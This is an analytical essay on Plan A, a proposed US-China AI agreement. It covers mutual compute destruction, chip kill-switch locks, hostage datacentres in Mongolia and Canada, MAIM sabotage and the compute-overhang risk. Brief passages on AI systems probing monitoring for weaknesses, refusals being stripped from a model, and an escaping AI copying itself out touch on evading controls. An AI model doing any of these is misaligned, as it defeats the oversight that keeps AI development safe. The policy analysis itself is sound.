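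A critic of Plan A doubted that China would feel it needed such a deal. China was perhaps eight months behind the United States in AI but ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, so a confident China might not feel threatened by a gap of a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepted that this would weaken the case for China's joining. He added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because whoever is falling behind generally does. Salib and Goldstein's threat would be most useful while China is behind but still thinks it can catch up.

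### Plan A's missing procedure

The same critic's main complaint was that Plan A explains at length how the United States and China would see each other's chips and how each could destroy the other's, but has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement about what the chips may be used for. In the scenario, the two countries and others form a Consortium, which bans a training method if most members, weighted by power, consider it unsafe. The critic asked whether the plan was "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", because he expected the two leaders to argue and threaten each other, with the destruction of both countries' datacentres as the only defined penalty.

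He contrasted this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose dispute system is supposed to produce different outcomes from a contest of strength. A country that thinks another has broken the rules must first consult it, and can then ask a panel to decide. The panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may retaliate up to a limit set by an arbitrator. In 2019, for example, an arbitrator allowed the United States to take countermeasures against the European Union worth up to about $7.5 billion a year over subsidies to Airbus. Although the dispute was large and bitter, neither side had to choose between accepting the subsidies and ending transatlantic trade.

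The critic thought the gap would make governments reluctant to sign, because they would be exchanging a vague risk from AI for a definite risk that a rival could wreck a growing part of their economy. The gap also leaves Plan A's good results unexplained. The Consortium in the story makes sensible decisions, such as pausing at the right time, but nothing in its design makes that likely. He didn't think the omission was an accident, since a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

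Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and thought they had chosen well. They would gladly adopt a better scheme if somebody proposed one, and might work on one later. He argued that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present, and governments would handle disputes as they arose.

This is plausible as a comparison between Plan A and no deal at all. Governments that can see a dangerous training run have at least a chance to object before it finishes. But it doesn't address the point about signing, since a government has to accept the vulnerability before it gets the benefits. A detailed procedure also wouldn't be enough if a powerful member stopped supporting it. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and a country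 that loses a case can now often stall the case by appealing.

A modest procedure would still help. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for an advisory board with one member from each side of a dispute and one independent member. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. Plan A could use a similar board and require a developer to pause a disputed training run while the board deliberated. If the board found against the run and the developer continued anyway, the other side could cut that country's next allocation of chips by a set amount. A two-week pause would be much less harmful than destroying datacentres, and it would give both leaders an excuse to back down.

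### When a party suspends or leaves

The Iran deal, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions, had the strongest enforcement procedure of any recent arms-control agreement. A country that accused Iran of a serious breach could take the complaint through about 35 days of talks and then to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China couldn't stop the sanctions from returning. This "snapback" solved the problem that the MIRI agreement's consensus rule would create.

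The snapback of UN sanctions didn't save the Iran nuclear deal, because the United States was the first major party to abandon the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year later. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council refused, arguing that it had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany finally triggered it in August 2025. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions.

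New START failed more quietly. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though the treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limit on warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026.

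In both cases the aggrieved side could mostly only stop keeping its own promises. That was tolerable under New START because neither country could build a decisive number of missiles quickly or without satellites detecting it. AI would leave much less time to respond. If a country expelled inspectors from a datacentre with 100,000 H100s and ran it for a year, it could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 3,000 times the MIRI cap.

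The MIRI agreement tries to deal with this by making it slow and difficult to leave. A country that leaves must give up its large clusters during a one-year notice period, compared with three months' notice under New START, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict, and they acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. A superpower that had decided to leave an AI agreement would have even less reason to hand over its chips. The other members could take them only by force, unless the agreement had already put the chips where those members could get to them.

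## Placing datacentres within a rival's reach as a pledge

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), an arrangement in which the United States and China would each build their new datacentres where the other could destroy them. The datacentres would be compute collateral, meaning property that a government stands to lose if it breaks the rules.

### Why a hostage makes a promise believable

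A rival's promise is hard to believe if the rival may later do better by breaking it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders could not take it to court if it failed to repay.

Rulers once secured treaties by exchanging hostages, often their own children, who lived at the other court and would suffer if their family broke the agreement. Schelling saw the nuclear balance as a modern, much larger version of this custom, with each country's population in the other's power. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept their own cities exposed to attack.

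A government that has given a pledge does better by keeping its promise if

G < q × V,

where G is what it would gain by cheating, V is the value it places on the pledge, and q is the chance that the rival notices the cheating and destroys the pledge. If cheating would bring in $2 trillion and the rival would respond half the time, the pledge has to be worth more than $4 trillion.

Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a customer wants a supplier to build a machine that is useless for anyone else's orders. The supplier fears that the customer will cancel, so the customer hands over something valuable that it will lose if it cancels. But the supplier might then invent a breach to keep the pledge, so a good pledge is worth a lot to the giver and very little to the holder. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally and should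 send the ugly one as the hostage, because her captor would be less tempted to keep her.

### Codes, locations and zones

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains MACD in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The threat covers datacentres built after the deal. Its main purpose is to return both countries to roughly where they started if the deal collapses. Otherwise, they would resume the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped.

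Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group, puts numbers on this danger. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take

365 / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and

365 / 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040.

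Covering only new datacentres is therefore enough. After 100-fold growth, chips from before the deal would supply about 1 percent of the world's compute.

Each government would have two ways to disable the other's chips. The first is a lock in the chip. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. A chip that stopped receiving them would stop working. Each message would probably need an expiry time and a digital signature that only the rival could produce, so that the chip's owner could neither reuse an old message nor forge a new one.

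If each message expires after a day, the owner can keep computing for up to a day after the rival stops sending them, which by 2040 might be enough time for the whole intelligence explosion. But with a one-minute expiry, a damaged cable could shut down much of a country's AI.

A government might also worry that the other side had found a way around the lock. The second method, which is cruder but harder to cheat, is to build datacentres where the rival's troops could take them over if the deal collapsed. The United States would build in Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, and China would build in Canada.

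Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck their own chips before the soldiers capture them. This helps with Williamson's problem, since a government that expects the chips to be destroyed has little reason to invade for them. Kokotajlo prefers foreign sites because Chinese missiles aimed at the datacentres of Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. Forethought also suggests keeping the owner's armed forces away from the host country, because they might hold off an attack long enough for the owner to finish what it had started.

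Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, though he thinks either might be enough. Some people told his team that the United States would never build its datacentres in Mongolia, and others thought politicians would never trust a technical lock.

Destroying the datacentres would achieve little if the owner could quickly replace them. Forethought says Plan A therefore confines chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. According to *Introducing Plan A*, AI-assisted growth would be legal only in such zones, so the pledge would grow with the economy. If total output doubled every year and all the growth took place in the zones, after five years they would produce about 97 percent of total output (1 − 1/2⁵).

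Neither signatory controls all the factories that matter. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have their own interests and bargaining power. They would want something in return for letting two larger countries use their industries as collateral.

The design also works less well once a third power can build frontier AI. Forethought imagines that Europe has caught up and has put some datacentres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy the datacentres it could not reach itself, and China and Europe might race together instead. Chips that needed messages from both the United States and China would prevent this, but either country could then switch off Europe's AI.

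### What sets off destruction, and who decides

Kokotajlo describes three situations in which a government might destroy its rival's datacentres. The rival might start an intelligence explosion and ignore demands to stop. It might prevent others from seeing what its datacentres were doing. Or the two countries might come into conflict for an unrelated reason, such as a war over Taiwan. Such a war wouldn't itself break any rule about AI, but it would probably end the cooperation that kept the datacentres safe, so Kokotajlo wants the new compute destroyed in that case too.

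No court or committee has to approve a government's decision to destroy its rival's datacentres. Each government judges the danger for itself and would have to assume that it would lose its own datacentres in return. Kokotajlo wants this loss to be large enough that nobody uses the power in a quarrel over tariffs, but not so large that a government would accept conquest instead.

In the Plan A story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI systems pick up new skills while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique because a model could change after passing its safety tests, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. Kokotajlo doubts that a threat to destroy all of China's compute over this would be credible, and expects the United States to use tariffs, export controls and ordinary diplomatic pressure. In the story, Xi agrees to a ban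 if the United States adopts one too.

Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb the datacentres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would conflict with the agreement Trump and Xi reached in November, which by the American account was to keep humans involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Automatically halting the "continue" messages might be compatible with the agreement, since no weapon is involved.

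### The compute each side would keep

Under Plan A, each country could also hold some compute in "cold storage", outside the threat. Forethought says the stored amounts match what each country had before the deal, so the shares are very different from those of the compute in use by 2040:

| | United States | China | Others | China to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active compute, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1 to 1.75 |
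| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1 to 10 |

If the two countries carried out the threat in full, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Both would lose nearly everything in absolute terms. Suppose that the world's active compute in 2040 is 10,000 times the stock before the deal, and that cold storage equals that earlier stock. American compute would fall by a factor of about

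(0.35 × 10,000) / 0.80 ≈ 4,400,

and Chinese compute by a factor of

(0.20 × 10,000) / 0.08 = 25,000.

This is a defect by Williamson's test, under which a pledge should be of little use to its holder. An American government that cared mostly about staying ahead of China might welcome the destruction even if China had broken no rule. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan suggested that China might trigger the destruction to gain an economic advantage if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did. Either government might refuse to sign if it feared the other would act this way.

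The result depends heavily on the starting shares, and 8 percent may be too low for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 percent and expects 15 percent by 2031, with a little under 70 percent for the United States. If cold storage followed those figures, destruction would leave China with between a fifth and a quarter of America's compute. But the forecast measures compute by electricity use, which would overstate China's share if Chinese chips do less work per watt.

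Both sides would also keep what they had learned after the hardware was destroyed. China would have the best published algorithms and, in Forethought's view, probably the latest chip technology too. It would be weaker than just before the destruction but better placed to compete than it is now. The US might object to that as strongly as China would to the 1-to-10 ratio.

### Sabotage without an agreement

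Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on the existing vulnerability of datacentres and doesn't require anyone to increase it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage deters such attempts.

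The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. It could then interfere secretly, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a datacentre or its power supply, and finally attack the site physically. To keep the escalation under control, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want AI datacentres built far from cities and open enough that a rival can see what they are being used for.

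Williamson distinguished commitments that two parties exchange to protect a relationship from threats that one party makes to gain an advantage. MACD is an exchange of commitments, while MAIM rests on threats. MAIM requires no treaty or host country, and a government could start preparing for it now. Its milder steps also let a government respond to a breach that is too small to justify destroying everything. But the attacker has to find and reach sites that the owner is free to hide and defend, and the last step is an attack on the rival's home territory. In September, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reported that an American expert had recommended military strikes on Chinese datacentres to stop China from achieving superintelligence. Kokotajlo's foreign sites are meant to make such an attack unnecessary.

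MACD could adopt gradual steps. If each datacentre had its own "continue" messages, a government could cut off a single site for a week and then restore it. That would be far less drastic than sending troops into Mongolia and would provide one of the intermediate penalties that Plan A lacks.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi calls MACD a version of MAIM. Plan A didn't mention MAIM when it first came out. Hendrycks complained in an online discussion that the omission "would constitute plagiarism in any other context", and said he had told the AI Futures Project about it before publication. The Plan A side replied that it was an oversight and promised to add a footnote. Hendrycks had a fair claim to credit, since both schemes deter a dangerous project by making its datacentres easy to disable. Plan A's addition is that each side deliberately puts its own datacentres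 at risk.

### What the host countries would gain and risk

Mongolia has almost no AI industry, and Kokotajlo thinks it might welcome the chance to get involved. In return for land, it could ask for money, part-ownership of the datacentres or the right to see how they were used. It would also have some physical power over the chips, because they would be on its territory. Kokotajlo calls this a huge concession to the hosts. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for another country.

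Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American datacentre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If delay cost Chinese projects in Canada a similar amount, Canada could charge a high price just for issuing permits quickly. Carnegie also ranks Canada among the more competitive countries for datacentres.

Mongolia would be a harder place to build. Its power stations have a total capacity of between one and two gigawatts, and a million current AI chips would use more than one gigawatt. The United States would have to build new power plants as well as datacentres, and most supplies and data cables would have to cross Chinese or Russian territory. China could disrupt the sites without soldiers or codes, for instance by holding up spare parts at the border during a trade dispute. Russia could threaten them too, although the deal gives it no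 such role.

American investment would fit Mongolia's policy since the 1990s of balancing its two neighbours with ties to more distant countries. But here the government would be inviting the Americans in on the understanding that Chinese troops might follow them in.

Friedman objects that Plan A treats host countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He calls the datacentres "valuable economic hostages" and warns that their vulnerability could tempt a government to strike first, seize them, or destroy them because of a false alarm. Even without such a deal, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that datacentres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. The host would be harmed too, and could lose jobs, tax revenue and AI services overnight because of a dispute it had no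 part in.

Canadian voters might object for other reasons. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Zvi quotes, couldn't see them letting China build thousands of datacentres, especially if Canada was chosen because it made a "soft target for the US". Zvi doesn't think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out. But Canada barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks in 2022 on security grounds, and in 2025 President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state. It would be difficult to persuade Canadians to accept a deal that let American troops seize buildings in their country, however much they were paid.

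Current American policy also discourages countries from hosting Chinese AI projects. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a leaked State Department letter that told 35 partner countries they could not join both American and Chinese AI initiatives. A country that wanted to host Chinese datacentres would need an exception from Washington and would want it in writing.

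If a rival stopped the "continue" messages, the chips would stop working, but the buildings, the power plants and the people nearby would be unharmed. If it sent troops or missiles, that would be a foreign attack on the host country's soil. A sensible host would therefore insist that the rival try stopping the messages first, and that the datacentres be far from its towns in case that failed. It could also ask for the right to keep the power plants afterwards, which in Mongolia might be worth more than the datacentres' rent.

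## Whether the threat to destroy compute would hold

Foreign datacentres and chip locks deter cheating only if each government expects the other to use them. Forethought sets three conditions for that. The injured government must detect a breach quickly, be able to destroy the cheat's compute quickly, and choose to do it. All three have to hold, so their chances multiply. A pledge works if G < q × V, and the chance of punishment, q, is

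q = (chance of detection) × (chance of choosing to act) × (chance that the attack works).

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that cheating is detected, a 50 percent chance that other governments then choose to attack, and a 90 percent chance that the attack succeeds. The chance q that the cheater loses its pledged compute is then about 40 percent, and the pledge must be worth about 2.5 times what the government would gain by cheating. If the chance of choosing to attack falls to 10 percent, the pledge must be worth about 12 times the gain. A lasting monopoly on superintelligence might be worth more to a government than anything it could pledge, so a threat it only half believes could easily fail to deter it.

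### The compute overhang

From about 2030, Plan A holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing. This creates an overhang of computing power that the rules keep out of dangerous AI research but that a country could use for such research if the deal broke down. Forethought calls this overhang "dry tinder".

In the scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year until 2034, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. This amounts to about two tenfold increases by 2033 and four by 2040. Under Forethought's rule, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so an explosion after a collapse would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040 (5⁴ = 625).

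In his follow-up to *Plan A*, Larsen put the factor at six, with a range from 3.5 to 8. Small differences matter a great deal after four tenfold increases. For an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
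| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

These figures are extrapolated from the AI Futures Project's estimate for a tenfold cut in compute to a 10,000-fold increase. They also rest on the assumptions that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, that it would otherwise have taken a year, and that a country could switch all its chips to AI research at once. But inspectors would have removed the networks between racks that ordinary training needs, so a country that cheated might need days or weeks to reinstall them.

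A further assumption is that extra chips speed up every part of the research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are free. If such waiting made up 5 percent of the original year, the explosion in 2040 would take

365 × (0.05 + 0.95 / 625) ≈ 19 days.

The 14-hour figure is therefore best read as a warning about the trend's direction. But even 19 days is very little time for two rival governments to reach an agreement.

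The overhang includes methods as well as hardware. Because Plan A makes research public, a country that broke the deal could immediately use every banned method. More companies and countries would also have enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion as the 2030s went on, so the deal would depend on more of them keeping their promises.

One reviewer of Plan A thought the risk depended less on the speed of an intelligence explosion than on how much researchers knew about alignment when it began, and a deal that lasted until 2035 would give them five more years to learn. He also pointed out that nobody has to run an explosion at full speed. A single careful developer could slow down, but two governments that each feared the other would finish within a week would have a strong reason not to.

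Whether the overhang is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. Suppose every such failure leads to a race, and a deal that holds leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent with no deal or a failed one would expect Plan A to cut it to about 50 percent (0.52 × 5 + 0.48 × 99). Someone who puts it at 10 percent with no deal, but 50 percent after a failed one, would expect Plan A to raise it to about 27 percent. Forethought makes the same argument qualitatively. In its optimistic case, a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, but Plan A supplies the chips needed for one.

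A collapse would do more harm after 2033, when the overhang is much larger. If the yearly risk were constant, the 48 percent chance of collapse would divide into about 18 percentage points before 2033 and 30 in the seven years after. But if reliable lie detectors make cheating harder in the late 2030s, as the plan predicts, collapses would be less likely when they would do the most harm.

### Detecting and stopping a breach in time

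Suppose a government needs one day to detect a breach, two to decide how to respond and one to shut down the other side's chips. Those four days are about 1 percent of an intelligence explosion that lasts a year and 27 percent of one that lasts 15 days. An explosion that took 14 hours would be over before the government detected the breach.

A country that cheated would have to choose between speed and secrecy, though. To go as fast as possible, it would have to take its chips away from businesses and public services, and people would notice within minutes. If it secretly diverted 1 percent of the chips in 2040, the fivefold rule implies that the explosion would take 25 times longer, or about 15 days. The most dangerous plan would probably be to work slowly in secret at first, then use every available chip for the final stage. Inspectors would have to catch the secret stage, because they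 could do little about the last few hours.

Forethought worries that a cheating party could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. It proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but accepts that this is awkward because the people who improve the monitoring need to study the same weaknesses. A government with physical control of a model might also be able to remove the refusals.

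A party that cheats could copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before losing its datacentres, and begin the next race with a head start. *Introducing Plan A* relies on network connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and on guards who search people as they leave. These precautions should work against a thief or an escaping AI system. They are less reassuring when the datacentre's owner does the smuggling, particularly of algorithms, which can fit in a short document.

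Stopping the chips may also be harder than it appears. A government that planned to cheat would have months to disable the locks, prepare attacks on its rival's forces and get troops ready to defend the sites. Its rival would have to respond with whatever it had in place at the time.

In one quantitative model from research on MAIM, destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's present compute barely delays its AI development, because the country adds more computing power each year than it did the year before. Attacks on chip factories cause a far longer delay, but only if they come early. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack causes a delay of more than three years. A government could also cancel much of the delay by giving its surviving chips to its leading company.

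The modeller concluded that strikes can delay a rival but can't hold it back indefinitely. Strikes would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have more sites to hit and less military reach. MACD avoids some of these problems because each side places its sites, including the factories, within the other's reach. Even after a perfect attack, though, both governments would still have their cold storage, their engineers and the published algorithms, so the race would resume at a slower pace.

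### The choice after a breach

Forethought is most concerned about whether a government would go through with it. Suppose China discovers that the United States has started an intelligence explosion. China can destroy the American datacentres and lose its own when the United States retaliates, or it can leave them alone and race. Let m be the chance of catastrophe if China races, n the chance that remains after both sides lose their compute, X the loss in a catastrophe, and L China's loss from the destruction of its own datacentres and everything that depends on them. Racing has an expected loss of m × X, and destruction costs L + n × X. Destruction is the better choice if

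(m − n) × X > L.

Suppose a country would lose 50 years of output in a catastrophe and five years of output by destroying the compute, and that a 2 percent risk of catastrophe would remain afterwards.

| Chance of catastrophe if China races | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from destruction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 years | 6 years | Race |
| 12% | 6 years | 6 years | Either |
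| 30% | 15 years | 6 years | Destroy |

American officials would do this calculation from China's side before deciding whether to cheat. If they thought Chinese leaders put the risk at 5 percent, they would expect China to race, and the threat would not deter the United States from cheating. Whether the threat works depends on what each government believes about the other's fears, and governments have good reasons to exaggerate how afraid they are.

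The result also depends on how far ahead a leader looks. A leader who cared only about the next ten years would count a catastrophe as a loss of ten years' output, so would destroy the datacentres only if the risk from racing exceeded 52 percent.

Carrying out the threat would cost more every year. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of the country's output. If destruction cost a twentieth of a year's output, a risk of just over 2 percent would justify it. By the late 2030s, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, and China would lose its own in return. Forethought thinks this would wipe out most of both physical economies. It notes that Nvidia lobbied successfully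 against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against a decision to destroy compute. The growing overhang would probably make racing more dangerous too, so it isn't obvious that the balance would shift towards racing. But officials would have to weigh a certain and immediate loss against a danger they were guessing at.

So far, "catastrophe" has covered both misaligned AI and domination by a rival. The difference matters to China because destruction would leave it with about a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half. This would lower the risk from misaligned AI but might raise the risk of American domination. If Chinese leaders feared American domination more, n could be as large as m, and destruction would not be worthwhile however much they feared the race. China's threat is therefore believable only while its leaders take loss of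 control seriously. America's threat is more believable because destruction would widen its lead, but this also makes the threat easier to abuse.

### Why nuclear retaliation is different

The logic of nuclear deterrence, applied to datacentres, deters each side from destroying the other's, which is what a cheat would want. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack has already lost its cities and gives up little more by firing back, so an attacker who knows this doesn't attack. After a breach of Plan A, the wronged country still has all its datacentres and would lose them by punishing the cheat.

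Cold War Europe is a closer comparison. The United States threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet army overran its allies, even though the Soviet Union could have destroyed American cities in return. In 1961 President de Gaulle of France asked President Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Europe, partly because their deaths would make it hard for a president to stay out of the war. The Soviet army never attacked them, though nobody can be sure the threat was the reason. A doubtful threat can work if the punishment is terrible and the other side is cautious. However, a government close to superintelligence might expect to become invulnerable within weeks, which the Soviet Union didn't expect from an invasion.

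Friedman also argues that countries hide nuclear missiles in submarines so that they can wait out a false alarm and still retaliate, whereas datacentres in Mongolia or Canada would be exposed, so a government that expected to lose them might try to use them first. This objection is partly right. A government that feared it had only hours of computing left would be tempted to use them for the forbidden research. But striking first wouldn't disarm its rival, which could still use codes and soldiers to cut off or seize the government's chips after losing its own.

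Political will can also fade. The 1972 limits on missile defence lasted until George W. Bush decided to leave the treaty. Chatham House dates the decline of US-Russian arms control from that decision in 2002. The United States also took more than four years to suspend its part in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after first publicly accusing Russia of violations in 2014. That delay was tolerable with missiles, but a response that slow would be useless against an intelligence explosion that took two weeks.

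Forethought's idea of having AI systems carry out the destruction on their own would make the threat much more believable. But a single software error could then destroy much of two economies. Few leaders would accept that risk before they trusted AI completely, and by then they would have little need for the deal.

### Disputed warnings

The critic who complained that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes also doubted that anyone would know when to act. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect one. He asked readers to imagine nuclear deterrence if the only warning came from a panel of quarrelsome experts who agreed that missiles "had been launched or might have been launched".

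Critics of MAIM make the same objection. Nobody knows how much compute an intelligence explosion would take, or whether a sudden improvement in a model is the start of one. MAIM also requires every government to believe in superintelligence and to think its rivals are prepared to act on the same belief. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go to war to stop it. A nuclear test is also far easier to recognise than a dangerous training run. MAIM's milder steps, such as hacking, are easier to threaten, but it is unclear how long they would delay a determined government.

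Doubt raises the risk a government must see before it acts. If c is the chance that a suspected breach is real, destruction is worthwhile only if

c × (m − n) × X > L.

With the earlier numbers and a 40 percent chance that the breach is real, China should act only if the risk from racing exceeds 27 percent. A country that cheats could therefore protect itself by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

A temporary shutdown would be easier to justify than destroying the chips. If China withheld the "continue" messages for a week and the United States did the same, each might lose a week's output, or about 0.02 years. If inspectors could determine in that time whether the breach was real, lowering the risk of catastrophe by just 0.1 percentage points would justify the shutdown, even with a 40 percent chance that it was. The shutdown would also test whether the chips stop without the messages. Any chips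 that kept running would be much better evidence of cheating than any expert's opinion.

This seems to be the best answer to Forethought's worry that a government would deliberate until it was too late, because the government could stop the chips first and deliberate afterwards. But the locks have to work on most of the cheat's chips, and the messages have to expire within minutes once an intelligence explosion could take hours.

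### Using the threat for other purposes

A government that can easily use a penalty against cheating can also easily use it in other disputes. The same critic worried that a senile or unstable American president might trigger the destruction for no good reason, and that Chinese leaders would foresee this and refuse the deal. Since signs of an intelligence explosion are so ambiguous, he thought a sensible government would expect the threat to be used more often for other purposes than for its intended one.

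Kokotajlo counts on the size of the loss to keep governments from using the threat in other disputes. A government that would lose five years' output can't convincingly threaten outright destruction over anything worth less. But leaders can also take steps that only risk disaster, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. If a confrontation had a 1 percent chance of ending in destruction, the expected loss would be 0.05 years of output, or about 18 days' worth. A government might run that risk over a large trade dispute, and almost certainly would over Taiwan.

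Temporary shutdowns would make this worse, because so little is lost when one is ordered. The two governments could limit the abuse by allowing a shutdown only at a named site, for a fixed number of days, with inspectors admitted at once. They could also require whoever ordered it to pay compensation if the inspectors found nothing. A government could break these rules, but it would be openly in breach itself, which might restrain it in ordinary disputes.

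### A third AI power and a stronger China

With only two powers, an injured government knows that nobody else will act for it. Once Europe can build frontier AI, China and Europe might each wait for the other to punish an American breach, because the United States would retaliate against whichever did it. This is known as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose acting would harm each of them half as much as stopping the breach would benefit it. Either would act if it were alone. If they have to decide separately, the standard solution is for each to act half the time, so neither acts in a quarter of cases. They could talk first, but they might have only hours to do so.

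A third power could also gain from the destruction. By 2040, countries other than the United States and China would hold 45 percent of the world's active compute. If the two signatories destroyed only each other's datacentres, those countries would have nearly all the remaining compute. Neither signatory would want that, so the threat would be much less credible unless it covered everyone's datacentres.

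Forethought's other large worry is that Plan A strengthens China. China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute, and the publication rule would give it the best algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any compute, China would be much better placed to win than it is today. By the fivefold rule, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute takes five times as long to complete an intelligence explosion. At the shares Plan A expects in 2040, China would take only about one and a half times as long. If the United States needed 14 hours, China would need 21, so China could draw level by starting seven hours earlier. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would probably put one dictator in charge of the world.

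Friedman thinks this could prevent a deal altogether, because the US is most likely to refuse the concessions that would attract China, and China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. The plan's supporters acknowledge this tradeoff. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects China to agree partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. Forethought believes that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination, but would like to see versions that do more to preserve the current balance of power.

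That judgement is reasonable for someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger. An American official who thought alignment would probably be solved in time would see little benefit in return for the lost lead.

### Letting chips or software grow

The overhang exists because Plan A holds back software and lets hardware grow. Forethought leans towards doing the reverse, with governments banning new datacentres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, each country would have roughly the chips it started with. Larsen's follow-up to *Plan A* accepts that a version that limited compute could address the problem, and says it would be easier to enforce. One supporter who worked on the project prefers such a version and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

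| | More chips, software held back | Better software, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|
| After a collapse | An explosion could be hundreds of times faster | No speed-up from extra chips |
| Hidden chips worth 1.5% of the 2030 stock | 0.00015% of the stock by 2040 | Still 1.5% |
| How models reason | Mostly in written steps that people can read | Possibly in numbers that nobody can read |
| Hard to reverse | Datacentres, factories and the businesses built on them | Algorithms that have leaked |

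Hardware growth makes a breach at a declared site more dangerous, but it leaves hidden projects further behind. Freezing hardware limits that danger at the expense of letting hidden projects keep up. When a reader suggested dismantling the chip industry, including the machines that print chips and the teams who build them, a Plan A author thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better. The author's concern was that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a great deal in a world that had given up making chips, while it would gain little advantage in a world full of expert-level AI.

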